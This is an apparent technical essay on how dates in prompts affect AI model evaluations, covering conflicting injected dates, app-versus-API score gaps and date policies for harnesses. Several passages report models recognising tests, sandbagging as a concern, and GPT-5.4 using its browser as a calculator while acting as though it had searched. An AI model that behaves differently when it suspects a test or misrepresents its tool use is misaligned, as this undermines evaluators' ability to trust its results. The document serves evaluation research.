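The smallest detectable change is useful for planning a test, but *MOSAIC* (2026), a benchmark for conversational agents, warns that a study has not ruled out every effect above that size. To show which effects the results exclude, Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval.

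Suppose six of 96 answers switch, three in each direction. The score stays the same, and the 90% interval extends about 4.2 points either way, so the data exclude a larger change on questions like these. In Llama 3.2 3B's largest MMLU loss at a plausible date, eight answers became wrong and two became right. The same calculation there excludes only losses above about 11.6 points. Neither result is significant, but the first is much stronger evidence against a large effect on the score. These limits are approximate because so few answers switched, and they apply to the net score, not to churn.

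*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which looks for confounds in a test of whether models give in to users, distinguishes confirmed nulls from unresolved results. It treats one result as a confirmed null because data from 196 items ruled out an effect larger than 4.5 points, a limit set in advance. It calls another unresolved because the data ruled out only effects larger than 15.2 points.

An evaluator who sets no limit in advance can still report how large an effect the data rule out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures "exclusion bounds" and does not treat them as proof that two conditions are equivalent. The same practice helps with very large tests, where even an effect far too small to matter can be statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) had more than 11,000 paired trials, so it reported the tightest limit its data supported.

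Any such limit applies only to the setup that produced it. Kaplan trained a model on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful, and tested whether it had become more self-interested than a copy trained only on correct advice. The difference was 30 points with reasoning switched off, but 1.2 points and not significant with reasoning switched on. Reasoning can instead increase the effect of dates. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU scores varied more across dates when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. A null result from a test without reasoning may therefore not hold for an app in which the model reasons before answering.

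## When the prompt contains conflicting or simulated dates

Some tests can't use the real date. A simulated business runs on its own calendar, and a test built on saved search results makes sense only for the day they were saved. The evaluator therefore writes the required date into the prompt. If the provider's server also adds the real date, the model receives two conflicting dates.

*OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* describes this problem in a scheduling agent that reads search results from one particular day and picks the best next date for an appointment. In February 2026, the developer ran a simplified test on four models. GPT-5.2 and the two Gemini 3 models used the developer's date, 6 February, but GPT-5 mini gave the live one, 12 February. The developer's text had reached GPT-5 mini as a "developer instruction", which it ranked below the system message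 that held the live date.

In a hypothetical test, the saved results list free appointments on 9, 11 and 16 February, so the answer in the key is 9 February no matter when the test is run.

| Day of the run | Answer from a model that accepts 6 February | Answer from a model that follows the live date |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | 9 February | 9 February |
| 10 February | 9 February | 11 February |
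| 12 February | 9 February | 16 February |
| 20 February | 9 February | No appointment left |

The second model schedules correctly for the date it treats as current, but its score drops as the saved results age, even if it doesn't infer that it is being tested. The developer complained that such a test measures how a model resolves contradictory dates, a problem that would not come up in production. The forum test has only one answer from each model, so it can't show how often GPT-5 mini would use the server's date.

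### The Andon Labs simulation

Andon Labs, a company that tests models by having them run simulated businesses, ran into the same conflict in September 2025. Its simulation gave the date as 10 August 2026, while OpenAI's server gave the real date, 17 September 2025. *You can't eval GPT5 anymore* (2025), by Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, includes parts of GPT-5 mini's reasoning, which mention the conflict and contain a plan to ask the user whether to "simulate starting from August 10, 2026".

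In another excerpt, GPT-5 mini wrote that the simulation seemed simplified. It wrote that suppliers would accept payment by bank details and deliver to storage, and that the simulation would automatically deduct a $2 daily fee. Petersson concluded that a model that knows it is in a simulation starts to question other parts of it.

The first excerpt is good evidence that the conflict prompted the remark, because it mentions both dates. The second is weaker evidence because it doesn't mention the date, and a business whose suppliers do everything by email might look artificial on any date. The post doesn't include a comparison run with matching dates, so we can't tell how much the conflict added to the model's suspicion.

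One commenter asked why Andon Labs didn't replace the simulated date with today's. Petersson answered that the company couldn't then reproduce the test for later models. Another commenter objected that later models would know about events after any date written into the test. Petersson replied that Andon Labs had chosen a date in the future.

Setting a simulation on a future date only works for a while. 10 August 2026 has already passed, and models trained on later data will know what happened after it. Starting on the server's date would not have avoided the conflict for long either, because a simulated day is much shorter than a real one and the simulation would have moved past that date by its second day. This will happen in any simulation that runs much faster than real time, as long as the server supplies the live date.

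Petersson speculated that OpenAI had added the date to address a safety risk. OpenAI more likely added it for developers' convenience, the reason it gave for its earlier cutoff line.

### The request for an override

The August 2025 complaint *TO OPENAI* asked the company to remove its added message or let developers disable it with an API parameter. When Petersson's post appeared a month later, Ted Sanders, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, asked him whether a new parameter for overriding the date would be the best solution, and Petersson said it would be great.

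Sanders promised that OpenAI would take a serious look. His main worry was that dozens of small options together make an API confusing. When Petersson followed up, Sanders replied "Unfortunately not soon" and explained that the API team was mostly in favor but had higher priorities. The developer with the scheduling agent made the same request in February 2026 and preferred an override to an opt-out, because it would let the test prompt match the production prompt exactly.

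OpenAI does not appear to have added a parameter for overriding the date to its API. Its *Changelog* (2026) lists none in entries up to 5 November 2026. An undocumented option could exist, but it would be of little use to outside evaluators. The closest entry, from 30 October, describes an experimental setting in the Agents API, a newer service for building agents, that gives the model periodic reminders of the current time. The setting is off by default, and the entry doesn't mention a way to supply a different time.

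OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.5 advises developers to leave out the current date, but makes an exception for applications that need another reference point, such as the user's local date or the day a policy takes effect. These dates need not conflict with the current date, since a policy can take effect on a day other than today. The guide does not cover a simulated "today".

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, comes closer to letting an evaluator override the date. *Giving Codex CLI a Clock* (2026) describes a feature that inserts lines such as "Current time: 2026-08-29 14:32:07 UTC" into the conversation at regular intervals. The time comes from the computer's clock by default, but with one setting changed, Codex gets the time from the program controlling it. That program could supply a simulated time and advance it as the simulation proceeds, which would suit a test like Andon Labs' better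 than a single fixed date.

At the end of August 2026, this feature existed only in early test versions of Codex. It controls only the time that Codex inserts, so any live date from the server would remain. Because Codex inserts its reminders as developer messages, a model that ranks those below the system message, as GPT-5 mini did, might still use the server's date.

### A true date that the model disbelieves

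A model may not accept the date in its prompt even when no other date conflicts with it. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, a newsletter writer used it to edit nonfiction about recent events in AI. The system prompt correctly gave the date as 18 November 2025. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (2025) reports that, in summaries of its reasoning, the model treated the material as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date".

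The model assumed the real year was 2023 or 2024, so it treated a true date as an imagined future. It also doubted that GPT-5 existed, although OpenAI had released it in August. In another chat, the writer had the model look up recent news and then asked whether it was being evaluated. In its reasoning, the model even denied that Gemini 3 existed.

The date was therefore one of several details the model flagged as implausible, and the writer didn't test what happened without it. The writer also reports that Gemini 3 could reproduce the BIG-bench canary string, a marker that benchmark developers put in their files so that AI companies can exclude them from training data. The writer inferred that Google had probably trained the model on a lot of benchmark material. Such training might make a model more likely to treat a prompt as a test, whatever the prompt contains, though nobody has tested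 this explanation.

Another user saw similar reasoning from Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026. The model mistook news stories from that year for satire or an alternate reality, then treated the date in its prompt as further evidence that it was being tested.

In the same month, Gemini 3 Pro told the developer of the scheduling agent that it was 6 February 2026, with 100% confidence, because the system instruction had defined the date. Asking a model what day it is shows only whether it will repeat the date in its prompt. To find out whether the model regards that date as real, an evaluator has to read its reasoning on an ordinary task.

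### Stating a year and writing as if in it

A model can state a date without fully adopting it, perhaps partly because it has no single sense of the present. In the study by van Adrichem and colleagues, a year in the system prompt changed the year a model stated far more often than the year its verb tenses implied. The figures given earlier, 94.6% and 1.7%, come from one small model, a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 that the researchers had trained with a year in its system prompt. They also tested other models. Each percentage below is the share of 351 target years, from 1900 to 2250, for which the system prompt moved the model to exactly that year.

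| Model | Stated year matches | Year implied by tense matches |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, trained with a year in its system prompt | 94.6% | 1.7% |
| OLMo 2 1B, without that training | 50.7% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |

No model's implied year matched the target in more than 53.3% of cases. But the two measures don't always differ in the same direction, since the prompt changed Gemma 3 4B's verb tenses more reliably than the year it stated.

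The 1.7% figure also overstates the problem for most evaluations, because almost all of the target years are ones no evaluator would use. The year implied by the OLMo model's tenses stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever date the prompt gave, so it could match at most 12 of the 351 targets (3.4%). It matched six of those 12. The tenses implied 2029 when the prompt gave 2029, but 2023 when the prompt gave 2223. A simulated date a year or two from the present should cause a much smaller mismatch than one in the distant past or future.

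Experiments on the models' internals support the idea that the year a model states is separate from the year its verb tenses imply. In a larger OLMo 2 model, van Adrichem and colleagues copied the internal signal for the year from one prompt into another, and the verb tense changed to match the copied year. They found no comparable mechanism for the stated year. Switching off parts of the network affected different words depending on how they phrased the question. In the small model, editing the weights to change the tenses brought the implied year to within six years of the target, but the model still stated that it was 2022 or 2023.

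These results all concern the grammar of very short phrases in open models with at most 27 billion parameters. They show that a model can correctly report the date in its prompt while other parts of its output reflect the period of its training data. Nobody has shown that this mismatch explains Gemini 3's disbelief or changes how a model behaves in a simulation.

### Dates in the past

If the simulated date is in the past, the model's training data may cover later events. Economists face this problem when they test a model's forecasts on historical data, because they want to find out what it would have predicted at the time. A common remedy is to state an old date and tell the model to ignore any later information.

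In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) devised a way to check whether models follow instructions to ignore knowledge from after a given date. In one prompt, they give the date as 15 May 2005, list figures for US interest rates, growth and inflation, and ask for the interest rate a year later. They also instruct the model to use no knowledge from after 15 May 2002 except the figures provided. Their example answer includes a statement that the model relied only on information up to the 2002 date, and an argument that the rate should rise by about two percentage points, from 3% to about 5%. The actual rate on 15 May 2006 was 5%. The answer might reflect good economic reasoning or memory of the actual rate, and a reader can't tell which from the text alone.

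The first fake date test repeats the prompt but replaces 2005 with a date long after the model's release. The economic figures and the 2002 limit stay the same. A model that obeyed the limit would use the same information in both cases, so its repeated forecasts should follow the same distribution. If the distributions differ, the true date, 2005, probably let the model use later knowledge it was supposed to ignore.

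In the second test, the limit moves forward to the original forecast date, so the model may use everything up to May 2005. The true date can now legitimately help, because the model remembers the policy debates and business news of that spring, whereas it has no such memories for a date after its training ended. A difference in this test suggests that accuracy on historical dates will overstate how well the model forecasts the real future. This conclusion holds only if the model passed the first test. Otherwise, the difference could come from forbidden knowledge, missing background, or both.

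Eliseev and Seleznev tested Kimi K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on interest rates, inflation and growth, and none of the models passed either test. Failure is strong evidence that a model isn't treating the date as a mere label. It is weaker evidence of leaked knowledge, because even an irrelevant date can change an answer. The evidence of leakage is stronger if the difference between answers given a true date and a fake one is clearly larger than the difference between answers given two fake dates. Passing would not prove much, as Eliseev and Seleznev note, because a model could still have biases that the tests miss.

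Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found a similar result with GPT-4o in *The Memorization Problem*. They asked it whether US economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%, and told it to ignore all information from after 2010. Growth exceeded that threshold in about half of the quarters in the historical data, so guessing would be right about half the time. GPT-4o was right for 97.6% of quarters before the 2010 limit and 98.0% of those after it. If the instruction had worked, accuracy should have fallen after 2010. Accuracy was 40% for quarters after the model's real knowledge cutoff in October 2023, though that figure is based on fewer than ten quarters.

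A drop would not have proved that the instruction worked. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a model might recall the outcomes but imitate a worse forecaster, and its answers would look the same as those of a model that did not use that knowledge.

When an evaluator uses saved search results with an old date in the system prompt, the model still has any later information from its training. If the test involves predicting an event, the outcome may already be in its training data. A future date avoids this problem, but the model then lacks the background that a real user's assistant would have on that day from training or web search.

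### Does noticing the conflict change what a model does?

Petersson worried about date conflicts because models may behave differently when they know they are in a simulation. His example was sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI similarly counts evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, among the limits on what its alignment evaluations can show.

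GPT-5 mini's reasoning makes it very plausible that a contradictory date can alert a model to a simulation, but no one has measured whether this changes the model's behavior. Andon Labs published excerpts of the reasoning, but no scores with and without the conflict. In the one excerpt that mentions both dates, the model wrote that it could proceed and only wanted to clarify the starting date.

The user who tried Gemini 3 in February 2026 found that it nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but only after a lot of time and text spent on whether the year was real. The extra text could still lower its score on a test that limits output length. Under some dates, gpt-oss 20B lost many points because it ran out of room before it answered.

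When the dates conflicted, GPT-5 mini followed the server's date over the developer's, which would cause errors in any task that depends on the date. This is the best-supported change in behavior, and it doesn't require the model to suspect a test. It therefore makes a simple comparison between prompts with and without conflicting dates hard to interpret. If a simulated business earned less when the dates conflicted, the model might have held back because it recognized a test, or it might have planned its deliveries for the wrong week.

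An evaluator could distinguish between these explanations by using an open model such as gpt-oss 20B and setting both the date in its template and the date in the simulation. The dates would match in one set of runs and conflict in a second. In a third set, they would still conflict, but the prompt would state that the business is simulated and that its own calendar applies. Losses caused by confusion about the date should disappear in the third set, while losses caused by the model recognizing a test should remain, because the prompt contains an explicit statement that the business is simulated.

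The evaluator has to compare the sets of runs as they were assigned. It would not be enough to take only the runs with conflicting dates and compare those in which the model mentions a simulation with those in which it doesn't. A model might mention a simulation more often in runs that have already gone badly, and the remark would then look like the cause of the poor result.

A model might still detect a test even if all the dates it sees are consistent. One commenter on *You can't eval GPT5 anymore* argued that deployed assistants will usually have internet access, so missing or oddly limited access is evidence of a test. An evaluator in 2025 who wrote "2026" in a prompt could not supply the internet of 2026. Another commenter pointed out that a parameter for overriding the date would not help if the provider also ran web searches in the background, because the results would reflect the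 real date.

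## Whether adding the date makes an API test match the deployed assistant

An evaluator who wants to know how an assistant behaves in its app can copy the app's date line, or its whole published system prompt, into an API request. This makes the prompts more alike, but it may not make the answers more alike. The best evidence on whether it does comes from Wang and colleagues' comparison of apps and APIs.

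### Seven systems tested through the app and the API

The researchers tested two ChatGPT systems, three Claude systems and two Gemini systems between 6 March and 24 May 2026. Six of their nine benchmarks were shortened versions of general tests such as MMLU and GSM8K. The other three measured social bias, factual knowledge and sycophancy (siding with users even when they are wrong). The researchers asked each question five times in the app and five times through the API. They created new accounts and switched off memory and, where possible, tools. Gemini's app has no switch for web search, so they asked the model not to use it.

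All seven systems were more accurate through the API than in the app, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. The gap ranged from 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) to 4.6 points (GPT-5.4 Thinking). Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% of the time in the app.

The seven systems also ranked differently in the API and the app. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On the factual knowledge test, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, the correlation was 0.96. On MMLU it was only 0.11, but scores ranged only from about 92% to 96% on 96 questions, so a few lucky answers could change the order. The average of 0.52 is therefore mainly a reason to be cautious about rankings that depend on small differences.

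### How much of the gap could come from the date?

The app and the API received each question within seconds of each other, so a model update between days can't explain the gap. But the app adds its date line together with instructions on tone, safety and tools, so this comparison can't isolate the date's effect. That would also require testing the API with only the date line and with only the other instructions.

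Another detail suggests that the date explains little of the gap. GPT-5.4 Thinking had the largest average gap, yet its API requests probably already contained the date. Forum users had found that OpenAI's server adds a date to requests for the version the researchers used. If GPT-5.4 received a date through both the app and the API, the presence of a date can't account for its gap.

The date also doesn't easily explain why the app scored lower than the API in all seven systems. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested open models on multiple-choice questions, scores without a date fell within the range of scores with one. If a date sometimes raises scores and sometimes lowers them, it would not lower the app's score in every system, though frontier models might respond differently.

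A live date could make runs on different days disagree, but the largest gap in agreement, 18.4 points for GPT-5.4 Thinking on the WinoGrande test, came from trials that all ran on 8 March. The date could have changed only once during those trials, at midnight UTC.

### Copying the whole system prompt

For five of the seven systems, Wang and colleagues also added publicly circulated system prompts to their API requests. The paper and its appendices don't reproduce these prompts or state whether they contained a date. A circulated prompt might have an empty placeholder for the date, or the date when someone extracted the prompt. The experiment therefore tests the effect of adding an approximate copy of the deployed system prompt, but can't isolate the effect of the date line.

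With the added prompts, agreement between API runs fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the app's 94.8%. But the prompts brought the accuracy scores of the app and the API little or no closer. The mean gap between them, regardless of which scored higher, was 6.5 points without the prompts and 6.4 with them. The paper's table of results for 45 pairs of system and benchmark gives smaller averages, 3.8 points without the prompts and 4.2 with them, and doesn't explain the discrepancy.

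Averaging the signed gaps would have hidden this failure. In the same table, adding the prompts shrinks the API's average lead over the app from 3.4 points to 0.5. The prompts lowered API scores by about the right amount overall, but often on the wrong tests.

| System and benchmark | API alone | API with added prompt | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, WinoGrande | 97.0% | 92.2% | 92.0% |
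| GPT-5.4 Thinking, WinoGrande | 94.0% | 92.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, HellaSwag | 88.3% | 63.0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, sycophancy test | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, sycophancy test | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |

In WinoGrande, the model chooses which of two options fills a blank in a sentence, and in HellaSwag, it chooses how a described scene continues. Higher scores on the sycophancy test mean less sycophancy. The added prompt reproduced Gemini's app score on WinoGrande almost exactly, but it moved Claude Opus 4.6 further from its app score. With the prompt, GPT-5.3 Instant lost 25 points on HellaSwag, although the app had scored slightly higher than the bare API. An approximate prompt can therefore make an API test match the deployed app less closely than using no prompt.

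Changing the API's other settings did not make it match the app either. On two benchmarks, varying the settings that control randomness in four models' output never changed accuracy significantly. Changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in one of eight cases.

A perfect copy of the app's prompt might still make the API match the app, since the prompts added in these experiments may have been incomplete or out of date. A provider could repeat the experiment with the real ones. Some of the gap may also come from a different model, because the researchers matched the app and the API by model name, and providers don't reveal exactly which version answers in the app. Hidden routing, in which a provider sends some requests to another version or configuration, could also contribute to the gap. Scores on the social bias test did not differ significantly between three accounts with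 the same provider, which makes routing by account less likely but doesn't rule out other kinds.

### Why evaluators can't simply correct for the gap

Other comparisons have found large gaps between apps and APIs in both directions, so an evaluator cannot test through the API and adjust the result by a fixed amount.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) ran 56 conversations in which a language model played a user open to delusions and conspiracy theories. It used OpenAI's API endpoints for ChatGPT's own models, which reduces the uncertainty about whether the test matches the deployed assistant. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) gave four assistants both sides of the same personal conflict and counted how often they told each party it was in the right. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de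 Almeida and Pina, 2026) asked models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100.

| Comparison | Measure | API | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-4o | Negative behaviors per turn, weighted by strength | 12.7 | 7.4 |
| Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-5 | Negative behaviors per turn, weighted by strength | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Wang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Sides with both parties | 27% | 56% |
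| Klem and Peters, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Sides with both parties | 82% | 43% |
| Scarso and colleagues, Grok 4.1 Fast | Credibility rating | 75 | 5.5 |
| Scarso and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro | Credibility rating | 15 | 36 |

The difference for GPT-5 is too small to distinguish from chance, but the other differences are large. Grok's average is low because 13 of its 15 answers scored zero, which Scarso and colleagues interpret as a malfunction. DeepSeek is an exception to Klem and Peters's finding that apps were usually more sycophantic than APIs. An evaluator who raised DeepSeek's API sycophancy estimate to fit that pattern would have moved it further from the app's result.

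None of these studies changed only the date line, but an ordinary date would be a surprising cause of such large differences. Opus 4.1 refused to rate the ethnonationalist claim in all 15 runs in the Claude app, but rated it 25 every time through the API. In the tests by Zahran and colleagues, no plausible date significantly changed any model's refusal rate.

The gaps also change over time. In late October and early November 2025, Grok 4's app rated the claim anywhere from 10 to 92. By 8–11 November its ratings had settled between 70 and 75, while the API average stayed at 24.8. Grok's developer, xAI, published no explanation, though Elon Musk had shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompt. An evaluator testing only through the API would have missed the change, even with the correct date in every request.

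**Memory** is another difference between the API and the app. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, had 15 people give psychological questionnaires to chatbots they had used for more than six months. The scores differed from those of the same models on the API, but the study can't separate the effect of the app from the effect of each user's history. A new test account has no history, so even a test in the app may not match what a long-term user sees.

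### Replaying real conversations

Developers can test a model on real conversations instead of writing test prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Its researchers take ChatGPT conversations from an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Graders then count how often the replies contain various kinds of misbehavior, and the researchers compare those rates with the actual rates after release.

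Any such replay must use some date. Suppose a user asked in January, "What should I pack for this Friday?" If the replay keeps the January date, the date fits the conversation, but a model released in March may have training data from after that date. If the replay inserts a March date, "this Friday" refers to a different week and perhaps different weather. The paper doesn't state which date the replays contained. For the GPT-5.4 forecast, the conversations came from 11 December to 31 January and the real rates from 12 to 26 March, so the original dates would have been about six to fifteen weeks old.

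One comparison in the paper limits how much an old date could have mattered. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to replay both its own past conversations and GPT-5.2's. If they kept the original dates, the two sets differed in their dates as well as in the users' requests. Rates of misbehavior differed between the sets by at most a factor of about 2.5 in any category. Differences between the replay software and the real product caused much larger errors. The worst was a 21-fold underestimate of how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search.

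When the rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by at least half between models, replay still predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's existing tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no better overall than assuming that each rate would be the same as for GPT-5.2.

Realistic conversations also remove signs of a test that adding the date does not. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from evaluations. It labeled at least 98.9% of transcripts from every kind of traditional test as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was close to that for real ones. The model's reasoning mostly pointed to the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py", which adding the date would not change.

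For coding agents, matching the date also means restoring the files as they were on that date. OpenAI replayed employees' coding sessions with another model imitating the tools, then asked a third model to pick the real session from each pair of real and replayed sessions. At first, the third model mistook the replay for the real session only 11.6% of the time. After OpenAI supplied more context, including the code as it was during the original session, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

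Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Choosing a date for the system prompt is also harder with these older conversations, because the original date may be years before the model's knowledge cutoff and today's date may contradict what the user wrote.

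### What a matching date can and can't support

Adding the date to an API request may be enough to match the app on questions whose answers depend on the date. There is no good evidence that it brings API results closer to the app's on questions with fixed answers. Adding the date is easy and removes one known difference, but the app's other instructions, its tools and possibly its model version still differ from those in the API test.

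Claims about how often an app refuses requests, flatters users or encourages delusions therefore require testing in the app. So do claims that one app is slightly better than another, or that an app's behavior hasn't changed since an earlier test. If evaluators can test only a sample of questions in the app, they can run the same sample through the API at the same time to see whether the API is a reasonable substitute for testing that behavior.

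An API test is enough to support a claim about what a model can do under stated API settings. It can also test the real product when a company has built its assistant on the API. For example, a bank's evaluator can use the same provider, system prompt, date line and tools as the bank's assistant. The provider may add hidden text, but it will normally add the same text to customers' conversations.

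## Removing, fixing, varying or matching the date in an evaluation

Most evaluators don't choose the date in their prompts. On 28 August 2026, Zahran and colleagues checked the public code of eleven harnesses and leaderboards. None fixed the date by default or recorded it as a separate field in its results. Few saved the rendered prompt, which would show the date.

| Software | What applies the chat template | Saves the rendered prompt |
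|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | The harness, on request | On request |
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | The harness, on request | Yes, in restricted logs |
| HELM | The harness | In a cache |
| lighteval | The harness | On request, and in a cache |
| OpenCompass, EvalPlus, BigCodeBench | The harness | No |
| AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-Math | The harness, on request | No |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, simple-evals | The model's server | No |

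OpenCompass saves the prompt before the template is applied, so its files look complete but lack the date line that the template adds. Some tools save the time of the run, but that isn't a reliable substitute because the prompt may contain a different date. In the Open LLM Leaderboard's run of Llama 3.2 3B, the prompt contained a stale fallback date, which was discovered only because the leaderboard had saved its prompts.

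Zahran and colleagues screened 69 papers from major conferences in 2025 and 2026 and kept the 16 that used a model whose template inserts the current date. None of the 16 states the date in its prompts, although 13 name the type of GPU (the processor that runs the model) and ten give the setting for random word choice. Three have released code that can put a fixed date in the prompt, but the papers don't mention it. The date may matter more than the GPU. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the standard deviation of its accuracy, as a percentage of the average, was 0.48% across three types of GPU and 0.78% across dates.

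Little appears to have changed since August. Users of lm-evaluation-harness could already pass a date to the template through a general-purpose argument. The harness's guide, *Chat Templates*, explains how to apply a template and add a system instruction but doesn't mention the date.

The audit left out Inspect, a harness with over 200 ready-made evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, develops it with Meridian Labs, according to the institute's *Inspect*. The institute also reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behavior, builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. Inspect has the same gap as the audited software. For open models, it uses the model's own template when there is one, according to the institute's *Model Providers*. Users can replace or bypass the template, but the instructions for doing so don't mention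 a date setting. Inspect's changelog lists no such setting in the releases from 9 to 31 October 2026.

Inspect's logs can also omit the date. Each log entry contains the messages Inspect started with and the time the call finished, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.event*, but those messages don't include a date that the template adds. Inspect can also save the raw request, but by default it does so only for the first few calls to each model and for failed calls, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*. The raw request also doesn't include anything a provider's server added after receiving it.

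### Removing the date

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date from the template where possible and leaving everything else unchanged. The prompt then stays the same in any year, and nobody can pick a date to make a model look better. Removing the date suits claims about questions with fixed answers, such as "model A solves more of these algebra problems than model B".

They found that multiple-choice scores without a date fell within the range of scores with one, but this doesn't rule out a small effect from removing the date. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the range was 2.1 points wide, so a score about a point from the average would still have been inside it. They didn't make the same comparison for written answers.

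Removing only the date can take some work. In the Hugging Face discussion *Way to disable date-dependent formatting in `chat_template`?*, chrisjcundy asked whether this was possible without giving up the function that applies the template. An evaluator can edit the template and delete the date line. With Granite or Mistral, supplying a short system message removes the date but also the rest of the default message, so any change in the score could come from either removal.

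The main drawback of removing the date is that the test no longer resembles a product that gives the model the date. Its results therefore can't support claims about how an assistant handles current events, deadlines or its own outdated knowledge.

### Fixing the date

Zahran and colleagues recommend fixing the date, saving it with every result, and reporting it alongside the random seed and similar settings. Their reruns with the same date matched exactly, so fixing the date supports the claim that a model gets a certain score under a stated prompt and lets others check it.

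When an evaluation fixes the date in the system prompt, the score applies only to that date. Giving every model the same date doesn't guarantee a neutral comparison, because no single date suits them all. To avoid favoring a model, the evaluator should choose the date by a stated rule before seeing any results.

*The Five Definitions of 'Now' Inside Your LLM Prompt*, a tianpan.co blog post for developers, recommends using the date when the test questions were written. This keeps the answer key right for questions about "next month" or "the current version". It works less well for a benchmark that stays in use for years. For example, the 1 April 2024 date in simple-evals is 14 months before the knowledge cutoff in SmolLM3's template, so a prompt with both would imply that the model knows about events after the current date. For questions with fixed answers, a date after the cutoff of every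 model in the comparison avoids this. If a newer model's cutoff is after that date, the evaluator can pick a later one and rerun the older models.

Exact repetition also requires the same software. In a pilot by Zahran and colleagues, upgrading the Transformers library from version 4.48.2 to 4.55.0 changed 10 of 32 responses with the date unchanged. According to the changelog for Inspect, an evaluation harness, a release on 9 October 2026 changed the order of text and images in some prompts, which could shift scores on a rerun.

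Developers should also record the date when they train a model, because the template can insert it into the training examples. Zahran and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 64 examples and changed only the date. They compared the directions in which the first training update moved each model's parameters, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. For Llama 3.2 3B, the date from 2024 to 2026 that changed the direction most, among those they tried, scored 0.85 against the baseline date. A date found by search scored 0.19. They detected no difference in how the finished models behaved, but their tests were too weak to rule one out.

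### Varying the date

People who evaluate a model usually want to know how it performs in general, and one date is a small sample. Zahran and colleagues cite a 2024 call by Mizrahi and colleagues to test models with several versions of a prompt. For dates, that means running the test with several different dates in the system prompt, then reporting the average score and how much the scores vary.

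The cost is more computing. If scores on different dates have a standard deviation σ, the average over k random dates has a standard error of

σ/√k

For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the standard deviation of scores across dates is about 0.5 points. Averaging over four dates reduces the uncertainty due to the date to about 0.25 points, and averaging over 16 reduces it to about 0.13. An evaluation report should give the standard deviation and the number of dates, not just the gap between the best and worst scores.

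An evaluator who varies the date can still send exactly the same prompts again later by saving the list of dates. One design gives each question its own random date from a saved list, which takes no more computing than an ordinary run. The score then estimates the average over dates, but not how much the total would change from one date to another.

Varying the date can also reveal mistakes in a product. The tianpan.co post suggests moving the date forward by a year and checking that answers change only where they should. Someone has to label which questions have time-dependent answers before the test, because otherwise it is too easy to explain away an unwanted change.

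### Matching the deployed assistant

An evaluation meant to support a claim about a product must use the product's own prompt, including its live date. If a travel assistant's users ask about "next weekend", a test without the current date measures behavior they will never encounter. Of the four policies, only matching tests how the date interacts with the app's other instructions, provided the evaluator has those too. If an outside evaluator copies only the date line into an API request, the test will still differ from the app in other ways.

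The drawback of using the live date is that tomorrow's test will send a different prompt. The tianpan.co post gives the example of a customer support assistant that quoted last quarter's price sheet as current. When an engineer later replayed the request, the date had changed and the error didn't recur. If the company had saved the original date, the engineer could have restored it, along with the documents the assistant had retrieved.

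### Where the policies conflict

| Claim | Date policy |
|---|---|
| Model A solves more fixed-answer problems than model B | Remove the date, or fix it for both |
| Anyone can reproduce this score | Fix the date and save the prompt |
| The model usually scores about 70% | Vary the date and report the spread |
| The bank's assistant refuses 4% of harmless questions | Match the deployed prompt, including its live date |

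Some of these policies work well together, while others conflict. For example, a saved list of eight dates is both fixed and varied, and a company can test its live prompt with today's date, then save that date for an exact rerun.

Suppose a company replaces its March model with a new one in October. Testing both models with the same date shows whether the new model is better under that prompt, but using the dates each model was given while it was live comes closer to what users experienced. If the October date lowers the new model's performance, the same-date comparison could show an improvement that users never saw. The company needs both results to explain what changed for users and why.

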